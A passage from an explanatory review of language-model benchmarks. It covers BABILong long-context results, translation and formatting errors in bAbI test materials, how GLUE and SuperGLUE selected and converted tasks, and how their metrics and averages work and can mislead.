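| One | Median accuracy 99% | Most models satisfactory up to 4,000 tokens, GPT-4 up to 16,000, Gemini 1.5 Pro up to 64,000 |
| Two | Median 64%; only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro satisfactory | No model satisfactory |
| Three | Median 38%; best score below 80% | No model satisfactory |

Many of these models failed the two-fact and three-fact tasks even without added text, so their low scores on the long versions are little evidence of how length affects them. The one-fact task measures the effect of length better, because more than half of the models could do it without added text.

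Kuratov and colleagues also tried retrieval, in which a separate program picks out the sentences most similar to the question and passes only those to the model. The model then scored about 60% on the one-fact task, whatever the length of the text, and failed badly with two or three facts. Like simple word matching, the program tends to leave out needed sentences that share little with the question. It also lost the order of the sentences, which the model needs to find the latest location.

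Small models did much better after training. A version of RMT built on GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, outperformed GPT-4 on long texts, and a variant of it handled the one-fact task in texts of 50 million tokens. The bAbI stories use few different words, so these results may not mean that the model is a better reader. Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model can quickly learn the words that separate the story from the book. It can then discard the rest of the text, which is useful but much easier than understanding a book.

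Das and colleagues removed this cue by padding the stories with extra bAbI-style sentences instead of book text. On the one-fact task, every system they tested was less accurate than on the book version, including an RMT trained on BABILong texts of up to 16,000 tokens. The padded stories were no longer than 4,000 tokens, so length alone can't explain the drop.

### Newer results on long texts

*Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (Mehta, Yin and Durrett, 2026) uses an especially hard part of the three-fact task, stories in which an object enters the same place more than once. For example, the football goes from the bedroom to the garden and later from the bathroom to the garden. The right answer to "Where was the football before the garden?" is the bathroom, because the question refers to the latest move. A model that finds only the first move will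 answer "bedroom".

The tests used open models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The fine-tuned models had trained on 4,000 examples of up to 8,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent by text length.

| Model | Story alone | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 20.3 | 21.0 | 23.9 | 18.7 |
| Olmo3-7B, prompted | 31.2 | 21.6 | 19.7 | 14.1 |
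| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 95.4 | 93.1 | 88.9 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Randomized YaRN | 89.5 | 93.8 | 93.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, Randomized YaRN | 93.1 | 97.4 | 95.1 | 87.5 |

In BABILong's three-fact task, always giving the most common answer is right about 21% of the time. The prompted Qwen model was close to guessing at every length, so its score barely changes with length because it could hardly fall further.

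The fine-tuned models give better evidence about the effect of length. A language model receives a code for the position of each token, and a model trained on short texts is not trained on the codes for distant positions. Randomized YaRN assigns each token in a short training text a position code from a wider range, keeping the codes in increasing order. Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.9% at 128,000 tokens with this method, and 67.2% when trained with the same kind of codes but without the random positions. A good part of the decline on long texts therefore came from unfamiliar position codes rather than an inability to chain three facts.

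Mehta and colleagues describe the three-fact task as unsaturated even among frontier models, but they report no frontier scores for it. Their own experiments used much smaller models that could not write out their reasoning. Their remark is therefore weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026, as are the low scores of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024.

The language of the stories also matters. Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?*, translated seven kinds of bAbI task from English into six other languages. They padded the stories with passages that GPT-4 had written in a similar style, so that the relevant sentences would not stand out. When prompted to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 59.8% across the seven languages without padding and 25.3% at 128,000 tokens. When asked to answer without worked examples or written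 steps, it averaged 51.3% without padding and 31.7% at 128,000 tokens. Written reasoning raised accuracy on short stories but lowered it on the longest ones.

### Mistakes in the test materials

A wrong answer can also result from a flaw in the test. Hengle and colleagues translated the sentences by machine, one at a time, and the example they print contains several errors. The sentence in which Daniel picks up the football became "aprendió a jugar al fútbol allí" ("he learned to play football there") in Spanish. The object is a ball in the sentence that matters most for the answer, but the question is where football, the sport, was before the garden.

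The Chinese version of the same story uses a word for "corridor" throughout, but the expected answer is a word for "entrance hall". A model that correctly repeats the story's word would fail under the scoring rule. With step-by-step prompting at 16,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 scored 76% on basic questions in English and 51% in Chinese. Translation errors may explain some of that gap. One example doesn't show how common such errors are, but it is enough to cast doubt on the comparison between languages.

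BABILong has a smaller error in its instructions for the three-fact task. In a worked example, the question is where the football was before the bedroom, but the sample answer begins "Before the kitchen". The place given in the answer is correct, so the effect is probably slight, although the error is in the task where a clear example matters most.

The public bAbI generator also produces odd wording and answer formats. The raw output that Spiegelhalter and colleagues reprint includes "The office is west the kitchen", without "of", and gives the answer to a path-finding question as "e,s". A model trained on thousands of such examples will learn these conventions. A prompted model that answers "east, then south" has found the right path, but an exact string match would mark it wrong.

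### A pass with training and a pass without it

When a fine-tuned model passes, it has learned something that works on stories from one generator. How well that carries over to other stories depends on the model. GPT-3.5's scores on the next four tasks improved after Kuratov and colleagues fine-tuned it on the one-fact task, but the smaller Mistral-7B's scores on those tasks fell after the same fine-tuning.

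A model can master a harder bAbI task and still do poorly on an easier one. Das and colleagues built MemReasoner, a model that looks up facts one after another, and trained it on the two-fact task with the supporting facts marked. It was nearly perfect on that task but scored only 56% on one-fact questions, because it had learned a two-step procedure rather than how to take as many steps as a question needs.

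Spiegelhalter and colleagues compared a model trained on 1,000 examples per task, repeated many times, with one trained on a much larger set that used more names, rooms and objects. They tested both models on stories with entities that neither had seen in training. For the same total amount of training text, the model trained on the varied set did clearly better. A pass on unfamiliar names after varied training is better evidence of the skill than a higher score on the original test.

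If a prompted model has never trained on bAbI, it can't have learned the generator's patterns, so a pass is better evidence of abilities it already had. Kuratov and colleagues' argument that generated tests are safe from contamination holds only for newly generated stories, because the original files have been public for years. Developers can also train on the generator's output, as Spiegelhalter and colleagues did openly.

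A prompted model's general knowledge can help or hurt it on bAbI tasks, which affects what a pass shows. In the size questions, the model can answer without reading the story because the correct answer is usually the sensible one. But in one of the deduction stories, wolves are afraid of sheep, sheep are afraid of cats and cats are afraid of mice. A model that relies on what it knows about animals will do badly there, so a correct answer is good evidence that it followed the story.

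When a model is tested by prompting, a failure is harder to interpret than a pass. SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, scored 54.9% on the plain tasks when Spiegelhalter and colleagues gave it five worked examples per question. That average could reflect both missing skills and formatting errors, and it doesn't show which tasks lowered the score. To attribute a failure to a particular missing skill, a researcher would have to vary the wording, let the model write out its reasoning and check that it still fails.

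## Choosing and converting datasets for GLUE and SuperGLUE

Weston and colleagues controlled every sentence in the bAbI stories. The GLUE and SuperGLUE teams used datasets that other researchers had built for their own purposes, so they could only choose which datasets to include and change the format of some of them. Both choices affect which skills a task score can measure.

### The tasks

A GLUE system takes one or two sentences and returns a label or, in one task, a number. The RTE and WNLI examples below use sentences from the SuperGLUE paper, and the others are simple illustrations.

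| GLUE task | Intended skill | Input | Training examples | Text source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Judging grammar | One sentence | 8,500 | Books and articles on linguistics | "She put the book." Unacceptable |
| SST-2 | Recognising sentiment | One sentence | 67,000 | Film reviews | "A dull, lifeless sequel." Negative |
| MRPC | Recognising paraphrases | Two sentences | 3,700 | Online news | "Shares fell 5%." "The stock lost 5%." Same meaning |
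| STS-B | Grading similarity from 1 to 5 | Two sentences | 7,000 | Headlines, captions, inference data | "A man plays a guitar." "A man plays a flute." About 2 |
| QQP | Recognising repeated questions | Two questions | 364,000 | The website Quora | "How do I learn to swim?" "What's the best way to learn swimming?" Same meaning |
| MNLI | Inference | Premise and hypothesis | 393,000 | Ten genres, including speech, fiction and government reports | "The committee met on Monday." "The committee has never met." Contradiction |
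| QNLI | Finding the answer to a question | Question and sentence | 108,000 | Wikipedia | "Which company bottles Barq's?" "Barq's is an American soft drink." No answer here |
| RTE | Inference | Premise and hypothesis | 2,500 | News, Wikipedia | "Dana Reeve has died." "Christopher Reeve had an accident." Not entailed |
| WNLI | Resolving pronouns with common sense | Premise and hypothesis | 634 | Hand-written problems, with fiction for the test | See the conversion below |

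SuperGLUE also allows paragraphs, lists of possible answers and marked words.

| SuperGLUE task | Intended skill | Input | Training examples | Text source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answering yes/no questions | Passage and question | 9,427 | Google queries, Wikipedia | Is Barq's a Pepsi product? No |
| CB | Judging whether a speaker is committed to a claim | Short text and hypothesis | 250 | News, fiction, conversation | "Do you think we are setting a trend?" They are setting a trend: unknown |
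| COPA | Reasoning about causes | Premise and two alternatives | 400 | Blogs, a photography encyclopedia | Why did my body cast a shadow? The sun was rising |
| MultiRC | Combining several sentences | Paragraph, question and possible answers | 5,100 answers to 456 questions | Seven domains, including news and fiction | All five friends came to the party. Did the sick one recover? Yes |
| ReCoRD | Reading with common sense | Article and a sentence with a name missing | 101,000 | CNN, Daily Mail | Supply the missing name after reading about a vote in Puerto Rico |
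| RTE | Inference | As in GLUE | 2,500 | As in GLUE | As in GLUE |
| WiC | Telling word senses apart | Two snippets that share a word | 6,000 | Dictionaries and word databases | "Room and board." "He nailed boards across the windows." Different senses |
| WSC | Resolving pronouns with common sense | Text with a pronoun and a noun marked | 554 | Hand-written problems, with fiction for the test | Does "He" refer to Pete? No |

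Even a dataset that already fits the format may change when it is added to a benchmark. RTE combines data from four yearly competitions, some of which had three possible answers. For GLUE, Wang and colleagues merged "contradicts" and "leaves open" into one answer, so the task doesn't test whether a system can tell them apart.

### Why small datasets sit beside large ones

MNLI and QQP supply about 79% of GLUE's training examples, and the three smallest tasks supply less than 1%. But every task counts equally in the GLUE average, so a system that does well only on tasks with plentiful data loses many points.

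MNLI and RTE pose nearly the same problem with very different amounts of data, which makes them a good test of whether the small tasks reward transfer. Nangia and Bowman's *Human vs. Muppet* found that people did about equally well on both, scoring 92.0% on MNLI and 93.6% on RTE. BERT, a pretrained model that Google released in 2018, scored 86.7% on MNLI but only 70.1% on RTE when trained separately on each. Nangia and Bowman compared it with MT-DNN, a version of BERT trained on the tasks together, which was introduced in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019). MT-DNN matched BERT's score on MNLI but reached 81.4% on RTE. Nangia and Bowman suggest that its RTE classifier benefited from the MNLI examples. If so, this is the kind of transfer GLUE was meant to reward, and MNLI alone would not have revealed it.

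High scores on the large tasks partly reflect the amount of labelled training data. When Nangia and Bowman limited BERT to 500 training examples per task, its MNLI score fell from 86.7% to 61.8%. Its QNLI score fell much less, from 92.7% to 85.7%, possibly because both QNLI and some of BERT's pretraining text come from English Wikipedia.

GLUE's variety of genres turned out to be less of an obstacle. BERT scored 85.9% on the part of the MNLI test set with genres absent from the training set, less than a point below its score on familiar genres. SuperGLUE puts more emphasis on scarce data. Among its tasks, only ReCoRD has more than 10,000 training examples, and CB has 250.

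### From SQuAD questions to QNLI pairs

In SQuAD, a system reads a question and a Wikipedia paragraph, then marks the words in the paragraph that answer the question. This output doesn't fit GLUE's format, so GLUE turns each question into several yes/no problems.

The Wikipedia passage about Barq's, which SuperGLUE uses for a different task, can serve as an example. If someone had written the question "Which company bottles Barq's?", the SQuAD answer would be "the Coca-Cola Company". To convert the question, a program pairs it with each sentence of the paragraph, which is slightly shortened here.

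| Sentence | Shares a content word with the question? | Contains the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Barq's is an American soft drink. | Yes | No |
| Its brand of root beer contains caffeine. | No | No |
| The Barq family owns Barq's, but the Coca-Cola Company bottles it. | Yes | Yes |
| Until 2012 its name was Barq's Famous Olde Tyme Root Beer. | Yes | No |

The program then drops pairs whose question and sentence share few words, which would probably remove the sentence about caffeine. Each remaining pair gets a label showing whether the sentence contains the answer.

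GLUE's makers also wanted to stop systems from succeeding by matching words. They measured each sentence's similarity to the question by comparing averages of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. They kept all the cases in which the most similar sentence was the wrong one, and added an equal number in which the right sentence was the most similar but another was a close second. A program that always chose the most similar sentence would therefore be wrong in about half of the cases.

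After the conversion, a system no longer has to find the exact answer. The third sentence names both the Barq family and the Coca-Cola Company, and a SQuAD system has to identify which one does the bottling, while a QNLI system only has to recognise that the sentence contains the answer. The QNLI system also receives the sentence without the rest of the paragraph, so it can't use the earlier text to determine whose root beer is meant by "its".

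Converting SQuAD into QNLI also makes the task harder in some ways. Wang and colleagues point out that a SQuAD system can assume that the paragraph contains an answer and can rely more on words shared with the question, and that the conversion removes both advantages. They class QNLI as an inference task, which stretches the term, because a question makes no claim and so, strictly speaking, no sentence can entail it.

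GLUE's makers had to replace the first release of QNLI, and the way MT-DNN handles the task suggests what was wrong with it. MT-DNN's developers trained it to rank a sentence that contains the answer above one that doesn't, instead of judging each question-sentence pair alone. Suppose a model gives the third sentence in the table a 40% chance of containing the answer and the first sentence a 20% chance. If it judges them separately, it labels both "no" and gets one wrong. If it can use the fact that exactly one of them contains the answer, it picks the third and gets both right, without understanding either sentence any better.

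The replacement was no harder for a system that judged pairs one at a time, since Nangia and Bowman report that BERT scored 1.6 points higher on the new test set than on the old one. The old release remained in use as training data. The follow-up to MT-DNN, *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding* (2019), trained a ranking model on the first release and a classifier on the second, then merged the results on the test set. Two QNLI scores from that year may therefore come from systems solving different problems. SuperGLUE's rules forbid systems from sharing information between test examples.

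### From Winograd problems to WNLI

*A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) defines a Winograd schema as a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words. Both sentences contain an ambiguous pronoun, and the difference in wording changes what it refers to. Working out what the pronoun refers to appears to take common sense.

In one such problem, Mark lies to Pete, and the story ends, "He should have been more truthful." "He" refers to Mark, but would refer to Pete if the last word were "sceptical". A program that always picks the first name, or always picks the nearest one, would give the same answer to both versions and get exactly one right.

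GLUE turns a problem like this into inference by using the original text as the premise and replacing the pronoun with each candidate to make the hypotheses. The two versions of the story would produce four premise-hypothesis pairs.

| Last sentence of the premise | Hypothesis | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| He should have been more truthful. | Mark should have been more truthful. | Entailed |
| He should have been more truthful. | Pete should have been more truthful. | Not entailed |
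| He should have been more sceptical. | Mark should have been more sceptical. | Not entailed |
| He should have been more sceptical. | Pete should have been more sceptical. | Entailed |

GLUE scores each pair separately, so a system no longer has to choose between Mark and Pete. Suppose a system gives "Mark" a 90% chance of being right in the first version and "Pete" 60%. On the original problem it would choose Mark, which is correct, but on WNLI it would accept both hypotheses and get one of two right. If the percentages were reversed, it would choose the wrong man on the original problem and still get one of two right on WNLI. A system that scores 50% on WNLI could therefore score anywhere from 0% to 100% on the original problems. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores do not correspond systematically. The WNLI score also doesn't show whether a system got both versions of a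 schema right, which is what the paired design was meant to test.

The format can affect results even when the model and the problems stay the same. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, varied the set-up on two Winograd datasets and found that presenting the problems as multiple choice raised scores by 2 to 6 points. A system's lead of that size may therefore come entirely from the format rather than from better common-sense reasoning.

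Another flaw in WNLI is that premises from the training set often reappear in the development set with a different hypothesis and the opposite answer, as Wang and colleagues explain in the SuperGLUE paper. For example, the training set might pair a premise with "Mark should have been more truthful" (entailed), and the development set might pair the same premise with "Pete should have been more truthful" (not entailed). A model that has memorised "entailed" for that premise will get the second pair wrong.

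A system can easily memorise the 634 training examples, and Wang and colleagues note that one that does could score far below chance on the development set. Such a score would mean that the system had learned something about the training examples, but not how to resolve pronouns. The flaw also misleads developers, who normally use development scores to choose between versions of a model.

BERT's developers left WNLI out of their results and called it "problematic". Nangia and Bowman objected that people found the test problems easy, and that the small training set and lack of simple cues exposed a real weakness in the models. Both had a point, because the test problems could be sound even though the development set was flawed. Many teams submitted the most common answer for every WNLI example, so one ninth of their GLUE average did not measure how well their systems handled pronouns.

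SuperGLUE's WSC task fixes the flawed split by keeping each sentence in only one of the three sets. It also drops the inference format and marks the pronoun and a noun in the original text. But the system still classifies one noun at a time instead of choosing between candidates.

### How SuperGLUE's makers chose their tasks

SuperGLUE kept RTE and the Winograd problems from GLUE. Its creators asked other researchers to propose the remaining tasks and judged the roughly 30 proposals by six criteria.

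| Criterion | What the makers wanted | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Understanding of, and reasoning about, English texts | Other languages |
| Difficulty | Too hard for current systems, but solvable by most college-educated English speakers | Medical notes, scientific papers |
| Evaluability | An automatic score that agrees with human judgement | Some text generation tasks |
| Public data | Existing public training data, preferably with private test answers | Newly created datasets |
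| Format | Fairly simple inputs and outputs | QuAC, a set of questions asked in conversation |
| Licence | Free use and redistribution for research | Many medical datasets |

They then tested BERT and a group of people on the remaining candidates. They dropped tasks that people could not do without extensive training, and tasks on which BERT scored too close to people. The table shows five tasks that they left out. F1 is a measure of accuracy that suits tasks where some answers are more common than others.

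| Excluded task | What a system has to decide | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-Wiki | Whether two sentences with scrambled wording mean the same | 91.9% | 84% |
| GAP | Which of two names, if either, a pronoun refers to | 91.0 F1 | 94.9 F1 |
| Query Well-Formedness | Whether a question is well formed | 82.3% | 88.4% |
| Ultra-Fine Entity Typing | Whether a description fits a word or phrase | 55.0 F1 | 60.2 F1 |
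| Quora Insincere Questions | Whether a question is insincere | 67.2 F1 | 66.7 F1 |

Wang and colleagues don't give a fixed cut-off, but their results imply a rough one. The largest gap in this table is 6.1 points, on Query Well-Formedness. On the tasks they accepted, BERT trailed people by between 10.5 points, on WiC, and 35.7 points, on WSC.

The SuperGLUE paper calls its human scores conservative, because they depended on how clear the instructions were and how much effort the workers made. This hardly matters for PAWS-Wiki, because even if people had scored 100%, BERT would have been only 8.1 points behind, a smaller gap than on any accepted task. It matters much more for Quora Insincere Questions, where BERT had plenty of room to improve. The paper reports that it was hard to train people for that task, so better-trained workers might have revealed a large gap.

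GAP was left out of SuperGLUE partly because of how the task was converted. The original task requires a system to find the names and choose between them. The version tested for SuperGLUE gave the names in the input, so a system only had to choose between the first name, the second name and neither. BERT's 91.0 F1 therefore shows only that it was good at this simplified version.

### A mix that reflects BERT's weaknesses in 2019

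GAP and WSC both test whether a system can resolve pronouns. BERT did well on GAP but scored 64.3% on WSC, slightly worse than always giving the most common answer. Together, these results suggest that BERT could resolve many pronouns but had trouble with those that require common sense. SuperGLUE includes only WSC, so someone who saw just its results might conclude that BERT could hardly resolve pronouns. The filter selected hard examples of each skill, so SuperGLUE scores tend to underestimate how well BERT handled ordinary ones.

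A model with different strengths might do well on WSC but confuse the scrambled sentences in PAWS-Wiki, and SuperGLUE would not reveal that weakness. Bowman later warned about a stronger form of this effect, in which researchers use a model's mistakes to choose individual test examples. Developers then have a reason to build models that make different mistakes, even if they make just as many. The effect is probably weaker in SuperGLUE because its filter removed whole datasets and did not change the examples in the ones it kept.

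BERT was also no longer the best system. By the time SuperGLUE appeared, the best RTE score was 86.3%, compared with 93.6% for people. On WNLI, a new training method had raised the best score to 90.4%, compared with about 96% for people. These gaps of about 7 and 6 points were close to those that had led SuperGLUE's makers to reject other tasks. If they had filtered with the best system for each task, they might have dropped both tasks they kept from GLUE.

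Choosing SuperGLUE's tasks by difficulty was reasonable, because researchers can't measure progress on a test that models already pass. But it doesn't produce a balanced sample of language skills. A peer reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the machine learning conference where SuperGLUE appeared, asked whether there was a deeper motive than choosing "more difficult" tasks. The makers had looked for difficulty and variety among existing datasets rather than starting from a list of skills.

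### What the suites emphasise and leave out

Four of GLUE's nine tasks are inference tasks, three involve judging whether two texts are alike in meaning, and two use single sentences. Only MNLI and RTE were inference tasks originally; QNLI was converted from reading comprehension and WNLI from pronoun resolution. A system's results on all four inference tasks may rise together because they share a format, even if the underlying skills have little in common.

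Four of SuperGLUE's eight tasks test question answering (BoolQ, COPA, MultiRC and ReCoRD). Two others test inference, one tests word senses and one tests pronouns. The version that the NeurIPS reviewers saw had six tasks, without BoolQ or ReCoRD, and adding these two increased the share of question answering from a third to a half. A model that gains 10 points on every question-answering task therefore gains 5 points on the SuperGLUE average, while a 10-point gain on word senses adds only 1.25.

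COPA's place in the question-answering group is debatable. The SuperGLUE paper puts it there because a system chooses an answer to a question about a cause or an effect, but one of the reviewers listed it separately as a causality task, which leaves three question-answering tasks instead of four.

No task in either suite requires a system to write a sentence or hold a conversation. SuperGLUE's makers were open in principle to including generation tasks, but the usual automatic measures for translations and summaries often disagree with human judges. CB includes transcribed speech, but the system only has to judge a claim made in it. Both suites are entirely in English, and Wang and colleagues note that GLUE's training data doesn't cover every dialect of English.

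Most of these gaps follow from choices that made the suites practical. Automatic scoring let a website grade hundreds of systems at little cost, and simple formats let researchers try a new method without designing a separate model for each task. Measuring how well a model writes, converses or reads Hindi requires other tests.

### Whether any set of tasks could be general

Raji and colleagues argue that adding the missing tasks to a suite like GLUE would not make it a measure of general language understanding. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street storybook that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. Grover visits and finds an odd assortment of rooms, including a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads back outside. Adding rooms would not make the museum complete, because any collection is finite and reflects somebody's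 choices.

They also object that GLUE treats knowledge of language and knowledge of the world as similar in scope. Knowledge of English grammar is fairly self-contained and applies to almost any English text, while knowledge of the world has no clear boundary. A system might know that liars should be more truthful but not know why a body casts a shadow. A few hundred problems about everyday facts can show that a system knows some of them, but they are poor evidence about the others it would need.

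Raji and colleagues count two similarity and paraphrase tasks in GLUE, which has three, and wrongly describe SuperGLUE's call for proposals as having produced GLUE. These mistakes don't affect the main argument, since both suites relied on existing datasets.

Raji and colleagues are right that GLUE's average doesn't measure general understanding, but the main reason is that nobody can say what its tasks are a sample of. The finite number of tasks isn't enough to show this, because every exam and opinion poll also uses a finite sample. A poll of a thousand voters can represent millions because the pollster can define the electorate and draw names from it at random. Language understanding has no comparable population to draw from. Bowman similarly argues that test examples have no satisfying natural distribution. Random sentences from the web mostly test specific facts, and search queries reflect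 what people expect a search engine to understand.

GLUE can be useful even if its tasks aren't a representative sample of English. Bowman describes the goal as a model that already understands English when it starts learning a new task, and so needs only enough training data to learn what the possible answers are. To test progress towards this, the tasks only have to be varied enough that a method designed for one of them would do poorly on the rest.

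GLUE's early results support the defence. According to Wang and colleagues, the best system without multi-task training or any pretraining beyond single words scored 63.7. A system using ELMo, an early method for pretraining on whole sentences, scored 66.5. OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8 and BERT 80.2. The later systems reused much more of what they had learned in pretraining, and their higher averages suggest this helped on a range of tasks, though they also differed in size and design.

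GLUE and SuperGLUE only test transfer to tasks that developers know about in advance. Each task comes with its own training set, and developers can fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each one, as SuperGLUE's makers did with BERT. Good results show that pretraining is a useful starting point for these tasks. To find out whether it would help as much with an unfamiliar task, researchers would need to keep some tasks secret until the model was finished.

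This narrower reading is easy to forget when scores are reported outside the research literature. In January 2021, Microsoft called its model DeBERTa's passing of the human score on SuperGLUE "an important milestone toward general AI", a claim that Raji and colleagues cite as an example of misuse. Read as a result about transfer, the score showed that DeBERTa could learn eight known English tasks very well.

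## Turning task scores into one number

DeBERTa beat people on SuperGLUE by only half a point, 90.3 to 89.8. Both numbers are averages of eight task scores, three of which are averages of two metrics. A different but equally defensible way of combining the same scores can put people first.

### Metrics for a single task

| Metric | Tasks | Reason for using it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | SST-2, MNLI, QNLI, RTE, WNLI, BoolQ, COPA, WiC, WSC | Each answer is simply right or wrong |
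| Accuracy and F1 | MRPC, QQP, CB | Some answers are more common than others |
| F1 and exact match | MultiRC, ReCoRD | An answer can be partly right |
| Matthews correlation | CoLA | One answer is more common, and blind guessing should score 0 |
| Pearson and Spearman correlation | STS-B | The answer is a grade, not a category |

F1 looks at one of the possible answers, such as "paraphrase". Precision is the share of the system's "paraphrase" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the real paraphrases that it finds. F1 combines them, and is high only if both are high:

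F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 10 out of 100 sentence pairs are paraphrases. A program that always answers "no" is 90% accurate, but it finds no paraphrases, so its F1 is 0.

F1 is less helpful on MRPC, where 68% of the pairs are paraphrases. A program that always answers "yes" has a precision of 68% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 81. One of the baselines that Wang and colleagues trained for GLUE had an accuracy of 68.8% and an F1 of 80.2, so it had apparently learned almost nothing about paraphrase. Its MRPC score, the average of those two numbers, was still 74.5.

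CB has three possible answers, so SuperGLUE calculates an F1 for each and averages them, which gives a rare answer as much weight as a common one. A model that always chooses the most common answer is right 48.4% of the time, but its average F1 is 21.7, because it scores about 65 on that answer and 0 on the other two.

Exact match gives no credit for a partly right answer. One MultiRC question asks whether Susan's sick friend recovered, and three of the five suggested answers are true. A system that accepts two of the true answers and rejects the other three answers has perfect precision and a recall of two thirds. Its F1 on this question is 80, but its exact match is 0. In ReCoRD, F1 compares the words in the system's answer with those in the right answer. If the right answer is "Ricardo Rossello", then "Rossello" alone gets an F1 of 67 and an exact match of 0.

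The Matthews correlation uses all four kinds of outcome. For CoLA, TP is the number of acceptable sentences the system accepts, FN is the number of acceptable sentences it rejects, TN is the number of unacceptable sentences it rejects, and FP is the number of unacceptable sentences it accepts.

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Matthews correlation is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for blind guessing and −1 if every answer is wrong. Suppose 70 of 100 sentences are acceptable. A system that accepts all 100 has 70% accuracy and, by convention, a correlation of 0. A system that accepts 60 of the acceptable sentences and rejects 15 of the 30 unacceptable ones has only slightly higher accuracy, at 75%, but a correlation of 0.38. GLUE's diagnostic set uses a three-class version called R3.

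For STS-B, Pearson correlation measures how close the system's predicted grades x and the human grades y come to a straight-line relationship:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two sets. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of grades. If people grade four pairs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a system predicts 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0, Spearman is 1 because the order is perfect, but Pearson is only 0.81. Neither measure detects a constant error, so a system that grades every pair one point too high gets 1 on both.

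### The averaging rule

GLUE and SuperGLUE multiply correlations by 100 to put them on the same scale as percentages. If a task has two metrics, its score is their average. The suite's score is the unweighted average of the task scores.

The table applies this rule to BERT++, the strongest baseline in the SuperGLUE paper. BERT++ is BERT with extra training on related datasets for four of the tasks. The "fixed guess" column gives the score for choosing the most common answer every time. The last column, calculated from Wang and colleagues' figures, shows how much of the gap between that score and the human score BERT++ closed.

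| Task | BERT++ metrics | BERT++ score | Fixed guess | People | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 79.0 | 79.0 | 62.3 | 89.0 | 63% |
| CB | 84.7, 90.4 | 87.55 | 35.05 | 97.35 | 84% |
| COPA | 73.8 | 73.8 | 50.0 | 100 | 48% |
| MultiRC | 70.0, 24.1 | 47.05 | 30.7 | 66.85 | 45% |
| ReCoRD | 72.0, 71.3 | 71.65 | 32.95 | 91.5 | 66% |
| RTE | 79.0 | 79.0 | 50.3 | 93.6 | 66% |
| WiC | 69.5 | 69.5 | 50.0 | 80.0 | 65% |
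| WSC | 64.3 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 100 | −2% |
| Average | | 71.5 | 47.1 | 89.8 | 57% |

BERT++'s eight scores add up to 571.85, an average of 71.5. A program that doesn't read the input averages 47.1, so about two thirds of BERT++'s average requires no skill.

The task scores can also mislead when compared with each other. BERT++ has its lowest score, 47.05, on MultiRC, but that is well above guessing. It did no better than guessing on WSC, yet WSC adds 17 points more to the sum than MultiRC does.

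Averaging all eleven metrics equally would lower BERT++ to 70.7, because its weak exact-match score on MultiRC would count for more. Counting every test item equally would give ReCoRD more than half the weight, because it has more than half the items.

### Two systems with nearly the same average

Two of GLUE's baselines have almost the same overall score. One is a network trained separately on each task, with ELMo and an attention mechanism that lets it compare two sentences word by word. The other, GenSen, is a pretrained encoder that turns each sentence into a list of numbers.

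| Task | Attention and ELMo | GenSen |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 35.0 | 7.7 |
| SST-2 | 90.2 | 83.1 |
| MRPC | 74.5 | 79.8 |
| QQP | 76.3 | 71.4 |
| STS-B | 54.0 | 79.3 |
| MNLI | 76.8 | 71.4 |
| QNLI | 76.7 | 78.6 |
| RTE | 50.4 | 59.2 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| Average | 66.5 | 66.2 |
| Average without CoLA | 70.5 | 73.5 |

The two systems' averages differ by 0.3 points, but the first is much better at judging grammar (the CoLA task), and GenSen is much better at grading sentence similarity. Each scores higher on four tasks. The first system leads overall, but without CoLA it would trail by 3 points.

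Every baseline has the same WNLI score because Wang and colleagues replaced its predictions on that task with the most common answer. This adds 7.2 points to each baseline's average.

CoLA has such a large effect partly because of its scoring scale. Guessing scores 0 on CoLA and about 50 on a balanced two-way task such as QNLI, so a system that gets halfway from guessing to a perfect score gains 50 points on CoLA but only 25 on QNLI.

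If GLUE changed CoLA's scale so that guessing scored 50 and perfect answers still scored 100, the two systems would get 67.5 and 53.9 on CoLA, and GenSen would lead overall by 71.3 to 70.2. But guessing also scores 0 on STS-B, and changing that scale in the same way would put the first system back ahead, 72.7 to 72.4. The winner therefore depends on where the scales start, which no fact about language determines.

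### How much of a difference is chance

A test set is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. If a system gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

About two thirds of the time, a system's score on a sample of test questions falls within one standard error of the score it would get on an endless supply of similar questions. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 2.5 points for WSC, which has 146 test examples, 1.7 points for RTE, which has 300, and 0.3 points for ReCoRD, which has 10,000.

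Equal weighting carries this noise into the average. One WSC answer changes the WSC score by 0.68 points and the SuperGLUE average by 0.09, while one ReCoRD answer changes the average by about 0.001. In May 2021, the top two systems on SuperGLUE were 0.1 points apart, roughly the effect of one WSC answer.

For a system with 90% accuracy on every task, the standard error of the average is about 0.5 points. WSC, CB and RTE account for about four fifths of the variance. This estimate treats all answers as independent, which understates the error for MultiRC, where 1,800 answers belong to just 166 questions. DeBERTa's half-point lead over people was therefore about one standard error of its own score, without counting uncertainty in the human score.

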